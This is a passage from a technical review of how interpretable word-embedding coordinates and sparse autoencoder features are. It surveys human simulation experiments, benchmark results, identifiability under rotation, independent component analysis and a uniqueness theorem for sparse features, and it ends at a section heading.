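Whether training produces A or B depends on its details. A penalty on squared weights would instead produce (0.5, 0.5), which gives the new word 0.75. The two coordinates would not be exactly equal in real data, but the problem remains. In ordinary linear regression with two inputs of equal spread, a correlation of $r$ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-r^2)$, which is about 50 for $r = 0.99$. A weight of −4 could then be an accident of the sample, even if the data determine the sum of the two weights quite precisely.

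Real embeddings contain such pairs. Murphy and colleagues' table had two fruit coordinates for "pear", and Templeton's film classifier has large weights on "dreadful", "horrible", "dull" and "dreary". Those four weights have the same sign, so they don't obviously cancel out, but how the classifier divides the weight among them may be arbitrary. Templeton also acknowledges that sparse coding can assign very different sparse vectors to similar dense ones. Two near-synonyms could therefore depend on different coefficients.

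A reader could retrain the classifier on random samples of the texts and trust only the weight signs that stay the same. Interpreting similar coordinates together also helps. If both animal coordinates rise by 1, both classifiers' scores rise by 1, which is the only conclusion the training data support.

### What a sum of word vectors hides

Adding up the vectors removes word order, so "fabulous, not dull" and "dull, not fabulous" give the classifier the same input. Since Templeton's coordinates can be negative, words can also cancel each other out. A review with one word at 0.3 and another at −0.3 has the same total as a review in which neither word occurs. Many tiny values can also add up to a large one, as in the earlier example of a review that has a high "insect" total but mentions no insects.

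The sum does have one advantage for the reader. If $v_j(w)$ is the value of word $w$ on coordinate $j$, then

$$\sum_j \beta_j \sum_w v_j(w) = \sum_w \Big(\sum_j \beta_j v_j(w)\Big).$$

The part in large brackets is the same wherever the word appears, so every word has a fixed score. A user can compute these scores just as easily for dense fastText vectors, then rank the vocabulary from most positive to most negative. In the animal example, the two lists would show the disagreement, because the word at (1, 0.5) would score 3 in one and 1 in the other.

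A person can therefore read a linear classifier of this kind without readable coordinates. Readable coordinates do provide a shorter summary, with about 3,000 coefficients instead of 30,000 word scores, and sometimes make it easier to see a pattern that is hard to find in the scores, such as the preference for formal language. They might help more with a neural network, where a word's effect depends on the words around it. Templeton chose logistic regression because neural networks don't directly produce coefficients that a person can interpret, and left the use of readable coordinates in deep learning for later work.

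### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to test whether something is interpretable.

1. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, or part of it. Doctors might make diagnoses with the help of a model's explanations. An important baseline is how well explanations written by people help with the same task.
2. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task. They might predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to be different (counterfactual simulation).
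3. In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. A formal quantity such as sparsity stands in for interpretability, which is reasonable once experiments with people have shown that the quantity is a good substitute.

Almost all the evidence on word embeddings so far is either human-grounded or functionally grounded. Word intrusion and Mathew and colleagues' test with antonym scales are human-grounded. Coherence scores, Şenel and colleagues' category scores, cognitive load and stability across training runs are functionally grounded. So is the intrusion test when a language model takes it in place of people, though Paulo and Belrose checked the model's scores against human ones. Benara and colleagues took on a real scientific task, predicting brain activity, but they measured how accurate the predictions were, not what a scientist learned from the 29 questions.

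Doshi-Velez and Kim count the intrusion test as forward simulation because the judge has to tell a model's true output from a corrupted version. This classification fits topic models, whose output is the topics themselves. When word vectors feed a classifier, the relevant output is the classifier's decision, which the judge doesn't predict.

They also expect the right kind of explanation to vary with the situation. Someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has little time, while a scientist may study a model for days. A person challenging one decision needs the reasons for that decision, while a person looking for bias needs the general pattern. A list of the 20 largest coefficients might suit the person looking for bias but be nearly useless to the person challenging a decision.

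### Eight coefficients are harder than two

The most thorough test of whether people benefit from seeing a model's coefficients used apartment prices rather than words. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model.

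The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that predicted apartment prices from two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients and the other half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose typical apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were the same, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

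People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, below even those who saw none, apparently because they could not combine so much information.

Better guesses about the model did not help people use it better. On typical apartments, people would have done better to adopt the model's prediction than to adjust it, but those who saw the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than those who saw the opaque eight-feature one ($p = 0.5$). The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction for it was much too high because the model added $350,000 per bathroom. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national median, gave similar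 results.

The later experiments suggest that people had probably been too busy with the coefficients to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the harm from seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

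These features, such as bathrooms, have names that everyone understands. Templeton's film classifier, by contrast, has about 3,000 coefficients, with names that include "shall". A reader would presumably look only at the largest coefficients, but they form a simpler model than the one used to make the decisions.

### Predicting a text classifier

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a neural network's output. One task, similar to Templeton's, was to classify short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a simple linear model and shows that model's weights.

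In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then saw the 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its output and predicted the network's output for a changed version of that input. Thirty-two students took part and gave more than 2,100 answers.

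The design prevents two easy ways to get a good score. The explanations never covered the inputs used in the forward test, so they could not reveal the answers. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. Otherwise, a student could predict an accurate network's outputs well just by judging whether each review was positive.

On film reviews, students correctly predicted the network's output 62.7 percent of the time before they saw explanations. The explanations changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 ± 8.8 points. A method that shows the most similar known example improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points across both tasks. Those were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance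 alone would produce about one. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed modest benefits. It also found no evidence that the explanations people rated highly helped them more.

A neural network may be too complicated for people to predict, whatever explanation they are given. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore included a linear classifier with one coefficient per word. Its coordinates are close to ideal for readability, because each measures one word and has exactly the right name. The classifier sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with 87.8 percent accuracy. People are only about 60 percent accurate at this task, so participants had few good hunches of their own to rely on.

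The 173 participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews so that participants would not forget what they had learned. For each review, they guessed the classifier's answer and then tried to lower its confidence by editing the text. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. Some participants saw highlighted words in the training reviews, but nobody saw highlights in the test reviews. The table shows how often participants guessed correctly across the study and how well their edits worked in the test.

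| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Answers reversed | Drop in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, word coefficients | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, coefficients of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, the same coefficients and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

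None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, even for the linear classifier. Its coefficients do seem to have helped people lower its confidence by about 3 points more than they could without them. Arora and colleagues describe this as significant at the 5 percent level, but the interval in their results runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so the evidence is weak.

In the study in the last row, Arora and colleagues trained a linear classifier to imitate BERT and gave participants the 20 words with the largest coefficients for each category. They reversed BERT's classification two and a half times as often as people without explanations, but were no better at predicting it. A person can know a few words that push a classifier toward one category without knowing how the effects of all the words in a review add up.

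The linear result is discouraging for word vectors, but it does not show that coefficients are useless. Participants saw the coefficients only as highlights on 20 reviews and had to remember them. Anyone with the full list and a calculator could predict a linear classifier's output exactly. The experiment instead measured what people learned from the coefficients, which is closer to how most users would experience them.

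### Simulation tests with language models

Researchers are still running these experiments in 2026, mostly on explanations that language models produce. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal's two-phase design and has both people and language models make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual tests to compare a verbal summary of which input features mattered with the reasons a model writes for its own answer.

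Because tests with people are slow, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to imitate the first. The score is

$$\mathrm{Sim} = \mathrm{accuracy\ with\ explanations} - \mathrm{accuracy\ without\ them},$$

where accuracy means agreement with the first model's outputs.

Subtracting the second term matters because a capable predictor can do well without any explanation. Suppose a classifier with two categories is right 90 percent of the time and a language model is right 95 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 86$ percent of the inputs. On a set balanced in Hase and Bansal's way, they would agree on only 50 percent. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanations. Their scores may then be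 a poor measure of whether an explanation would help a person.

The explanations in these experiments are mostly written reasons or important input words. In an equivalent experiment for word vectors, people would see a classifier's named coordinates and try to predict its decisions.

### Readable units and practical tasks

Sparse autoencoders trained on language models provide the best evidence on whether readability scores predict usefulness, because researchers have tested so many of them in the same way. For *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 units, and evaluated them on eight measures.

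One of the measures is an automatic readability score. A language model writes a description of a unit from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the unit. Another measure, spurious correlation removal, comes close to the check that Templeton wanted. It starts with a classifier that is meant to recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. A program sets a small number of gender-related units to zero and measures how much better the classifier then recognises professions. This works well only if a few units contain most of the information about gender and little else.

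As the autoencoders grew larger, readability scores generally rose for every design, but most designs got worse at correcting biased classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the cause is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides a concept among narrower units. Narrower units are easier to describe, but a program has to find and remove more of them to eliminate gender. The researchers removed 20 units in their main comparison, and correction also declined when they removed other numbers of units.

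The exception was a design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together. It reconstructed the language model's activity slightly less well than the leading designs at the same sparsity, but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. Choosing an autoencoder by the standard trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction would have ruled it out. The result may depend on the language model, because Matryoshka's advantage in correcting biased classifiers appeared with Gemma 2 2B but not with the much smaller Pythia 160M. No people took part in these tests, so they show what a program can do with the units but not whether a person would choose the right ones.

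A useful unit also has to beat simpler methods. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder unit did better than those that used a single coordinate of the language model's own activity, which reached 65 percent. But Karvonen and colleagues report that methods without autoencoders did better on several of their tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers on a large collection of datasets and found no consistent advantage for those built on autoencoder units. On one of its datasets every method scored at least 0.99, and on another the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.86, so a researcher who tested only a few datasets could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

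The benchmark measures may be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to check six of SAEBench's evaluations. It uses an artificial model whose activity consists of about 16,000 known features, so one can calculate how good each autoencoder is and compare that with its benchmark score. This check is impossible with an ordinary language model because nobody knows its true features.

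### Searching large collections of text

Autoencoder units have been more successful for exploring data. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran documents through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the activity of 65,536 units, most of which had written descriptions. Each unit corresponds to one coordinate, and a document's value on that coordinate is the unit's highest activation on any token. Many tiny activations therefore can't add up to a large value, as they could in a sum, although a longer document still has more chances to reach a high one.

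To compare two collections, the method looks for units active in a larger share of the documents in one than in the other. On collections with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres, the top five units matched the known difference fairly well (0.75 out of 1 for genre and 0.8 for tone). In a comparison of chatbots, the method found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. Directly asking a language model to find such differences cost two to eight times as much and yielded smaller ones.

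In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten documents with an odd combination of features, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The units revealed the combination. A language model that read the collection found it only when the documents were in certain orders.

One reason for these successes is that a wrong name does little harm. Before comparing chatbots, Jiang and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of the most promising units. They then turned the descriptions into hypotheses and had a language model check each one against the actual responses. Templeton's reader has no such check, so if the name "shall" suggests the wrong idea, nothing in the classifier corrects it.

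### A language model with named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built names into a whole language model. Their Steerling-8B converts its internal activity into a sum of concept vectors just before it chooses the next words. The score of each possible output word $y$ is then exactly

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

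Here $W_y$ is the word's output vector, $\hat{k}$ is the contribution of 33,732 named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the contribution of a larger number of unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The last step is therefore a linear classifier like Templeton's, except that it chooses among the words in a vocabulary instead of between two kinds of film review. On average, the model performs within about 10 percent of similar-sized models whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

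A language model wrote the concept names, so Madsen and colleagues checked whether the names made sense to people. For each concept, they listed the words that are unusually common in texts about it. If "telescope" appeared in 2 percent of the texts about a concept and 0.1 percent of all texts, it would score 20. Nine annotators saw these lists for 100 concepts, without the model's names, and wrote their own. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases and an incoherent one in 17 percent.

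In a second stage, eight annotators rated several names for each of 34 concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 and the other annotators' names 3.50. Names of different but similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers selected them. The comparison with similar concepts makes this a better test of names than most word embeddings have had.

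However, it tests the concept library, not how people use the model. The word lists came from the annotated texts, so a good rating doesn't show that the concept is active in the model when it should be. Nobody had to predict what Steerling-8B would write or correct a mistake in it. The exact equation doesn't settle this either, because part of the score comes from concepts without names. Madsen and colleagues also accept that some named concepts overlap, which could cause the same problem as the two animal coordinates, with large positive and negative contributions that mean little separately.

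### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

Given results like these, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a different standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions with a goal outside interpretability research, such as better performance or safety. An action here is a decision people would not have made without the insight.

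They rate research on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action works. They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often do better at controlling what a language model writes.

By this standard, Templeton's discovery about "shall" is only a beginning. It suggests that the classifier may rate formal reviews too positively. Researchers could act on it by removing the coordinate, retraining the classifier and testing it on negative reviews in formal language. A stronger experiment would be to plant a misleading pattern in the training reviews and ask people to find and remove it. One group would see named coordinates, another would see unlabelled coordinates with their top words, and a third would see the word scores that any linear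 classifier provides. If people did just as well with the word scores, the named coordinates would have no practical advantage for this task.

A weakness of this standard is that people can act successfully on a model they don't understand. Arora and colleagues' cue words made it much easier to change BERT's answers but no easier to predict them. The explanation would therefore satisfy someone who wanted to manipulate the classifier, but not an auditor who needed to know how it would treat the next review. A definition based on action has to specify the action, and an embedding may then be interpretable for one purpose but not another.

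It could also undervalue research whose uses nobody can foresee. Orgad and colleagues consider exploratory work essential and don't want every study to lead to an immediate application. They cite a 2021 study in which Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory of keys and values. Geva and colleagues recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing what a model has learned.

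## Why the coordinates are not unique

The training of most word embeddings does not determine the table's axes. A table with completely different numbers could have fitted the same text equally well, but every test of a coordinate described so far takes the axes as given. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the training objective fix its parameters uniquely, or at least up to changes that make no difference to its users. Word2vec and GloVe are not identifiable. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) worked out how much their training leaves undetermined.

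### How much the objective leaves open

Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be the word vectors and the rows of a matrix $U$ the context vectors, each with $d$ coordinates. The product $UV$ then contains every inner product between a context and a word. Apart from GloVe's bias terms, word2vec and GloVe use the two sets of vectors only through this product. If $C$ is any invertible $d \times d$ matrix, meaning a transformation that another matrix can undo, then

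$$(UC^{-1})(CV) = UV.$$

Replacing $V$ with $CV$ and $U$ with $UC^{-1}$ therefore leaves the training objective unchanged. For instance, doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector changes none of the inner products between them.

Such a transformation can greatly change the word vectors and the angles between them. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model with Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) gives an example with three words at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). An invertible transformation moves them to (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375). The cosine between the first two words rises from 0 to 0.99. Word2vec's objective has the same value before and after the transformation, as long as the context vectors change to match.

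Cosine similarity survives far fewer changes: only rotations, reflections and multiplying every vector by the same number. For $d = 300$, the matrix $C$ contains $d^2 = 90{,}000$ free numbers. Rotations and reflections (together called orthogonal transformations) account for $d(d-1)/2 = 44{,}850$ of them, and overall scaling for one. That leaves

$$d^2 - \frac{d(d-1)}{2} - 1 = \frac{d(d+1)}{2} - 1 = 45{,}149$$

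free parameters that change cosines without changing the training objective.

Carrington and colleagues also measured how much this matters. They multiplied each of word2vec's 300 coordinates by its own factor, choosing the factors that gave the best match with human similarity ratings. The correlation on SimLex-999 rose from 0.441 to 0.583, although both tables satisfy the training objective equally well. As they acknowledge, this exaggerates the possible gain, because they fitted the 300 factors to the same word pairs they used for the test. They also tried 1,000 random transformations of a GloVe table, and the original scored near the top of the resulting range. So training doesn't pick a table at random from those that satisfy the objective equally well.

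### Four words and a rotation

Even if a table's cosines are trustworthy, a rotation can still remove its readable coordinates. Here are four words before and after a rotation by 45 degrees, which turns $(x, y)$ into $\left(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}, \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right)$:

| Word | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| dog | (1.8, 0.2) | (1.13, 1.41) |
| red | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
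| blue | (0.2, 1.8) | (−1.13, 1.41) |

In both tables, the cosine is 0.99 for "cat" and "dog", 0.22 for "dog" and "blue", and 0 for "cat" and "red". But the rotated table no longer has one coordinate for animals and one for colours. Its second coordinate is the same for all four words, so it has no top words to interpret. Its first coordinate has animals at one end and colours at the other, so a reader could still interpret it, but only as a contrast between the two groups.

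The effect is more severe in a real table. A random rotation of a 300-coordinate table turns each coordinate into a mixture of all 300 old ones, with weights of around $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.06. A word that had a 1 on a fruit coordinate and zeros everywhere else would then have small positive and negative values on every coordinate.

A score based on coordinates, such as word intrusion accuracy or Şenel and colleagues' category score, therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as the embedding. A low score could mean that the embedding contains no clear groups of words, or that the groups don't line up with the axes. In Musil and Mareček's study, annotators found more intruders after the researchers changed the axes, although both tables contained the same information.

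It is also possible to design a score that new axes cannot improve on average. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, scored coordinate $k$ by

$$\mathrm{interp}_k = \sum_{i,j} W_{ik}\, W_{jk}\, (W_i \cdot W_j),$$

where $W_i$ is the vector of word $i$, scaled to length 1, and $W_{ik}$ is its value on the coordinate. The score is high if similar words have similar values. Zobnin proved that the total over all coordinates stays the same under any rotation, so a rotation can only make some coordinates score higher at the expense of others.

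This doesn't mean that all axes are equally readable, because the score can be highest for a rotated coordinate on which the words hardly differ. If the vectors for the four words above all have length 1, that coordinate scores 4.93, the other rotated one scores 3.17, and each of the original coordinates scores 4.05. Zobnin did not compare the score with human judgments.

### What regularisation fixes

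Many training objectives include a penalty on large numbers, a form of regularisation. Mu and colleagues added the sum of all squared coordinates, in both the word and the context vectors, to word2vec's objective. They proved that the solutions with the same inner products are then exactly the rotations and reflections of one another, provided that both matrices have full rank (no coordinate is redundant). Doubling a coordinate in every word vector and halving it in every context vector still preserves the inner products, but it now changes the penalty. If the squares of that coordinate summed to 1 in each matrix, the sums become 4 and 0.25, and their contribution to the penalty rises from 2 to 4.25. A rotation preserves every vector's length, so it doesn't change the penalty. The penalty therefore makes the cosines well defined but doesn't determine the axes.

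The form of the penalty affects whether the cosines between vectors are unique. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems that learn vectors for users and items. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, a coordinate can still be stretched on one side and shrunk on the other without changing the product. When there are as many coordinates as items, one equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Separate penalties on the two matrices make the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best cosines for measuring similarity in meaning.

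*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from the training rather than from cosine similarity, and that fixing every vector's length at 1 removes the freedom to stretch coordinates. Rotations also preserve length, so the axes remain arbitrary under this constraint.

Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, encountered the same problem when measuring how uncertain a word vector is. Their method produces many plausible tables instead of one. With the usual squared penalty, a table and its negative are equally plausible, so the average of all plausible tables is zero everywhere. They solved this by fixing in advance the values of as many context vectors as there are coordinates. This makes the solution unique without restricting which inner products the model can represent. They can use any context words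 and any fixed values, as long as the fixed vectors form an invertible matrix.

### What the optimiser fixes

The optimiser, the rule that adjusts the numbers step by step, also affects the result, and it can depend on the axes even when the objective doesn't. Suppose the gradient, the direction in which the objective changes fastest, is (3, 1) for some word. Plain gradient descent moves the word's vector along (3, 1), whichever axes describe the space. The optimiser Adam gives each coordinate its own step size. Its first step is the same size on every coordinate with a nonzero gradient, so it moves the vector along (1, 1). If the axes were rotated so that one of them pointed along the gradient, only that coordinate would have a nonzero gradient, and Adam's first step would follow the gradient.

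Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out which optimisers give the same result up to rotation from any rotated starting point. Gradient descent does, with or without momentum, and so do the newer methods Muon and Shampoo. Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor do not. Singh tested all nine on recovering a hidden 40-by-40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. The first four all reached an error below 0.3 at some learning rate, while none of the other five did at any learning rate tested. In another experiment, two copies of a transformer started as the same function but with their internal coordinates rotated relative to each other. When trained with Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their attention weights differed by 56 percent.

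The standard word2vec program uses plain stochastic gradient descent, so its axes depend mainly on the random starting values. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the orientation as random on every run, which is why studies of stability compare cosines instead of coordinates. Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe with AdaGrad, which, like Adam, sets a separate step size for each parameter, so GloVe's axes may be less arbitrary.

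But an optimizer can favor certain axes without making them meaningful to a reader. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains language models less well after certain random rotations of their parameters. This shows that the standard axes help Adam train, but it doesn't show that people can interpret them. One could test this directly by randomly rotating a GloVe table trained with AdaGrad several times and repeating the intrusion test on each version. If the original scored no higher than the rotated copies, AdaGrad's use of the standard axes would not have made them easier to interpret.

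Gradient descent may also explain why trained tables have better cosines than randomly transformed ones. Singh notes that an idealised version with very small steps preserves the difference between the two factors' Gram matrices, which contain the squared lengths and inner products of their columns. If both sets of vectors start out small, this difference stays small, so neither set can become much larger than the other. Training then has some of the same effect as a squared penalty.

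### Ordering coordinates by size

The simplest way to choose axes is to impose a rule. Carrington and colleagues require the word coordinates to be at right angles to each other and equal in size ($VV^\top = I$), so the axes can only be rotated or reflected. They then require the context coordinates to be at right angles too, sort the coordinates by their size on the context side, and fix their signs. The result is unique unless two coordinates tie for size. The first constraint alone raised word2vec's correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 from 0.441 to 0.475, but lowered it on WordSim-353 from 0.700 to 0.645. They describe the choice as mathematically natural but not necessarily the best for word tasks.

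Zobnin instead rotates a finished table with the singular value decomposition, which changes no cosines. The first new axis is the direction along which the squared values of all the words have the largest sum. Each later axis is the direction with the largest sum among those at right angles to all the earlier axes. To check whether these axes recur, Zobnin trained two 100-coordinate fastText models on Russian Wikipedia and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis. The two models shared far more of these words after the rotation than before, at least on the first axes. The sums for later axes were nearly equal, so small differences between the models could change the order of those axes or mix them.

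Many of the leading axes were readable, with groups such as surnames, fairy-tale characters and foreign words. Others reflected the source, such as words from Wikipedia's discussion pages. However, the ordering rule does not select for readability, and a similar rule produced the unthemed hundredth component that Karkada and colleagues found in word2vec. For "cat", "dog", "red" and "blue", Zobnin's rule would choose the 45-degree rotation in the table above and put the coordinate that is equal for all four words first. This solution is unique up to sign, but it no longer has separate coordinates for animals and colours.

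*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which this kind of rule does find the right axes. It assumes that each vector is $e = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of underlying factors and $D$ is a matrix. Principal component analysis recovers the factors, apart from their order and signs, if they are uncorrelated, have unequal nonzero variances, and lie at right angles in the embedding. The four words violate two of these conditions because their animal and colour coordinates have equal variances and are perfectly correlated, with one falling by exactly as much as the other rises.

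### Independent component analysis

Another approach uses the shape of the cloud of words. Suppose a fruit factor and a music factor are each large for a few words and zero for the rest. A histogram of either factor has a tall peak at zero and long tails. An axis halfway between the two mixes them, and mixtures of independent quantities look more like a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution) than the quantities themselves. Independent component analysis therefore searches for the axes along which the distribution of words looks least like a bell curve.

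Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a bell curve. A factor that is zero for 95 percent of words, and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ for the rest, has an excess kurtosis of 17. The axis halfway between two such independent factors has an excess kurtosis of 8.5. The method could therefore distinguish the factors' own axes from the mixed one without using the words' meanings.

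In practice, the program first subtracts the mean, then rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1, a step called whitening. Whitening removes all the stretching and shearing that an invertible matrix can cause, so only a rotation or reflection remains to be chosen. Leemann and colleagues restate the classic guarantee that if the factors are independent, have nonzero variances, and include at most one Gaussian, then any transformation that makes the coordinates independent recovers the factors up to order and scale. The factors can lie at any angle to each other. The limit on Gaussian factors is unavoidable because a whitened cloud of them looks the same from every direction.

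Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 300-coordinate word vectors. The vector for "ferrari" was large on an axis for cars and an axis for Italian words. They scored the axes with an automatic version of the intrusion test, which compares the intruder's distance from the top words with the distances among the top words. A score of 1 means the intruder is no further away than the rest. Independent components scored 1.57 and principal components 1.13. ZCA, a form of whitening that stays as close as possible to the original axes, scored 1.04, which suggests that word2vec's own axes are close to arbitrary. Varimax, one of a family of rotations that aim for a few large values and many small ones, scored 1.26. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes an earlier use of this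 family on word vectors.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether the method cancels an arbitrary transformation, as the theory predicts. They used the axes it found to translate words from English into five other languages, before and after applying a different random rotation and scaling to each language's table. Accuracy with independent components barely changed, from 43.27 to 43.31 percent, while the accuracy of a method that fits a rotation to known translations fell from 78.41 to 20.19 percent. This is strong evidence that independent components don't depend on the table's original axes. The 43 percent is partly due to the tables having been aligned across languages beforehand. Accuracy was about 19 percent for unaligned tables.

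Several limits remain:

- The factors behind word meanings probably aren't independent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) studies the dependence that remains between the "independent" components of word embeddings. Leemann and colleagues give height and weight as an example of naturally related concepts. Their own methods can separate dependent concepts, but they rely on how images change when a concept changes, and a word table offers nothing comparable.
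- The method returns as many components as the user asks for, even if some contain only noise. In Musil and Mareček's news vectors, about 30 percent of the components had no clear concentration of words at either end.
- The search starts from random values, so runs differ slightly. Most components have a clear counterpart in another run, and *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) groups components from different runs to find the reliable ones.
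- There can be no more components than original coordinates. A 300-coordinate table yields at most 300, although people distinguish far more concepts than that.

### A uniqueness theorem for sparse features

Sparsity can also determine the axes. The absolute values in the four-word table add up to 8 before the rotation and 10.7 after it, and no other rotation gives a sum below 8. A penalty on absolute values would therefore favour the animal and colour axes. Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders also allow more directions than coordinates, so they are not limited to 300 directions.

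In October 2026, a new theorem showed when such a description is unique. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the hypothesis that a model represents each input $x$ as

$$f(x) = A z(x).$$

The $M$ columns of $A$ are directions of length 1, and $z(x)$ lists how active each feature is. Together they form a dictionary of size $M$. The theorem has four assumptions:

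1. The equation holds exactly for every input, no activation is negative, and at most $K$ features are active at once.
2. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, $\lVert Av \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This lower restricted isometry property guarantees that two different descriptions with at most $K$ active features never produce the same vector.
3. The features are "$K$-rich". For every choice of $K$ features, there are inputs that use no others, and their activations vary so widely that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.
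4. The competing dictionary meets the same conditions on its directions, with $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active at once, and it is "efficient". This means that $m = M$ and $k = K$, or $k < K$, or $m < M$ and $k < 2K$.

Under these assumptions, any competing dictionary that reproduces every $f(x)$ exactly has the same features as the original, possibly in a different order. No dictionary can describe the inputs with fewer than $K$ active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ active features for some input. This is why Peng and colleagues call the features atomic. They proved restricted versions of their theorems and used AI to prove the final versions, then verified those proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

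The theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist, because it assumes the equation. It also doesn't apply directly to a word table. If $K$ is at least 2, a finite vocabulary can never be $K$-rich, since a finite number of lines through the origin contains all its points. The table also has too few words to meet the requirement on combinations. With 3,000 features and ten active at a time, there are about $10^{28}$ possible combinations, and Templeton's table had 30,000 words. Sparse word codes may still be unique, but proving it would take a different argument.

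### Testing for atomic features

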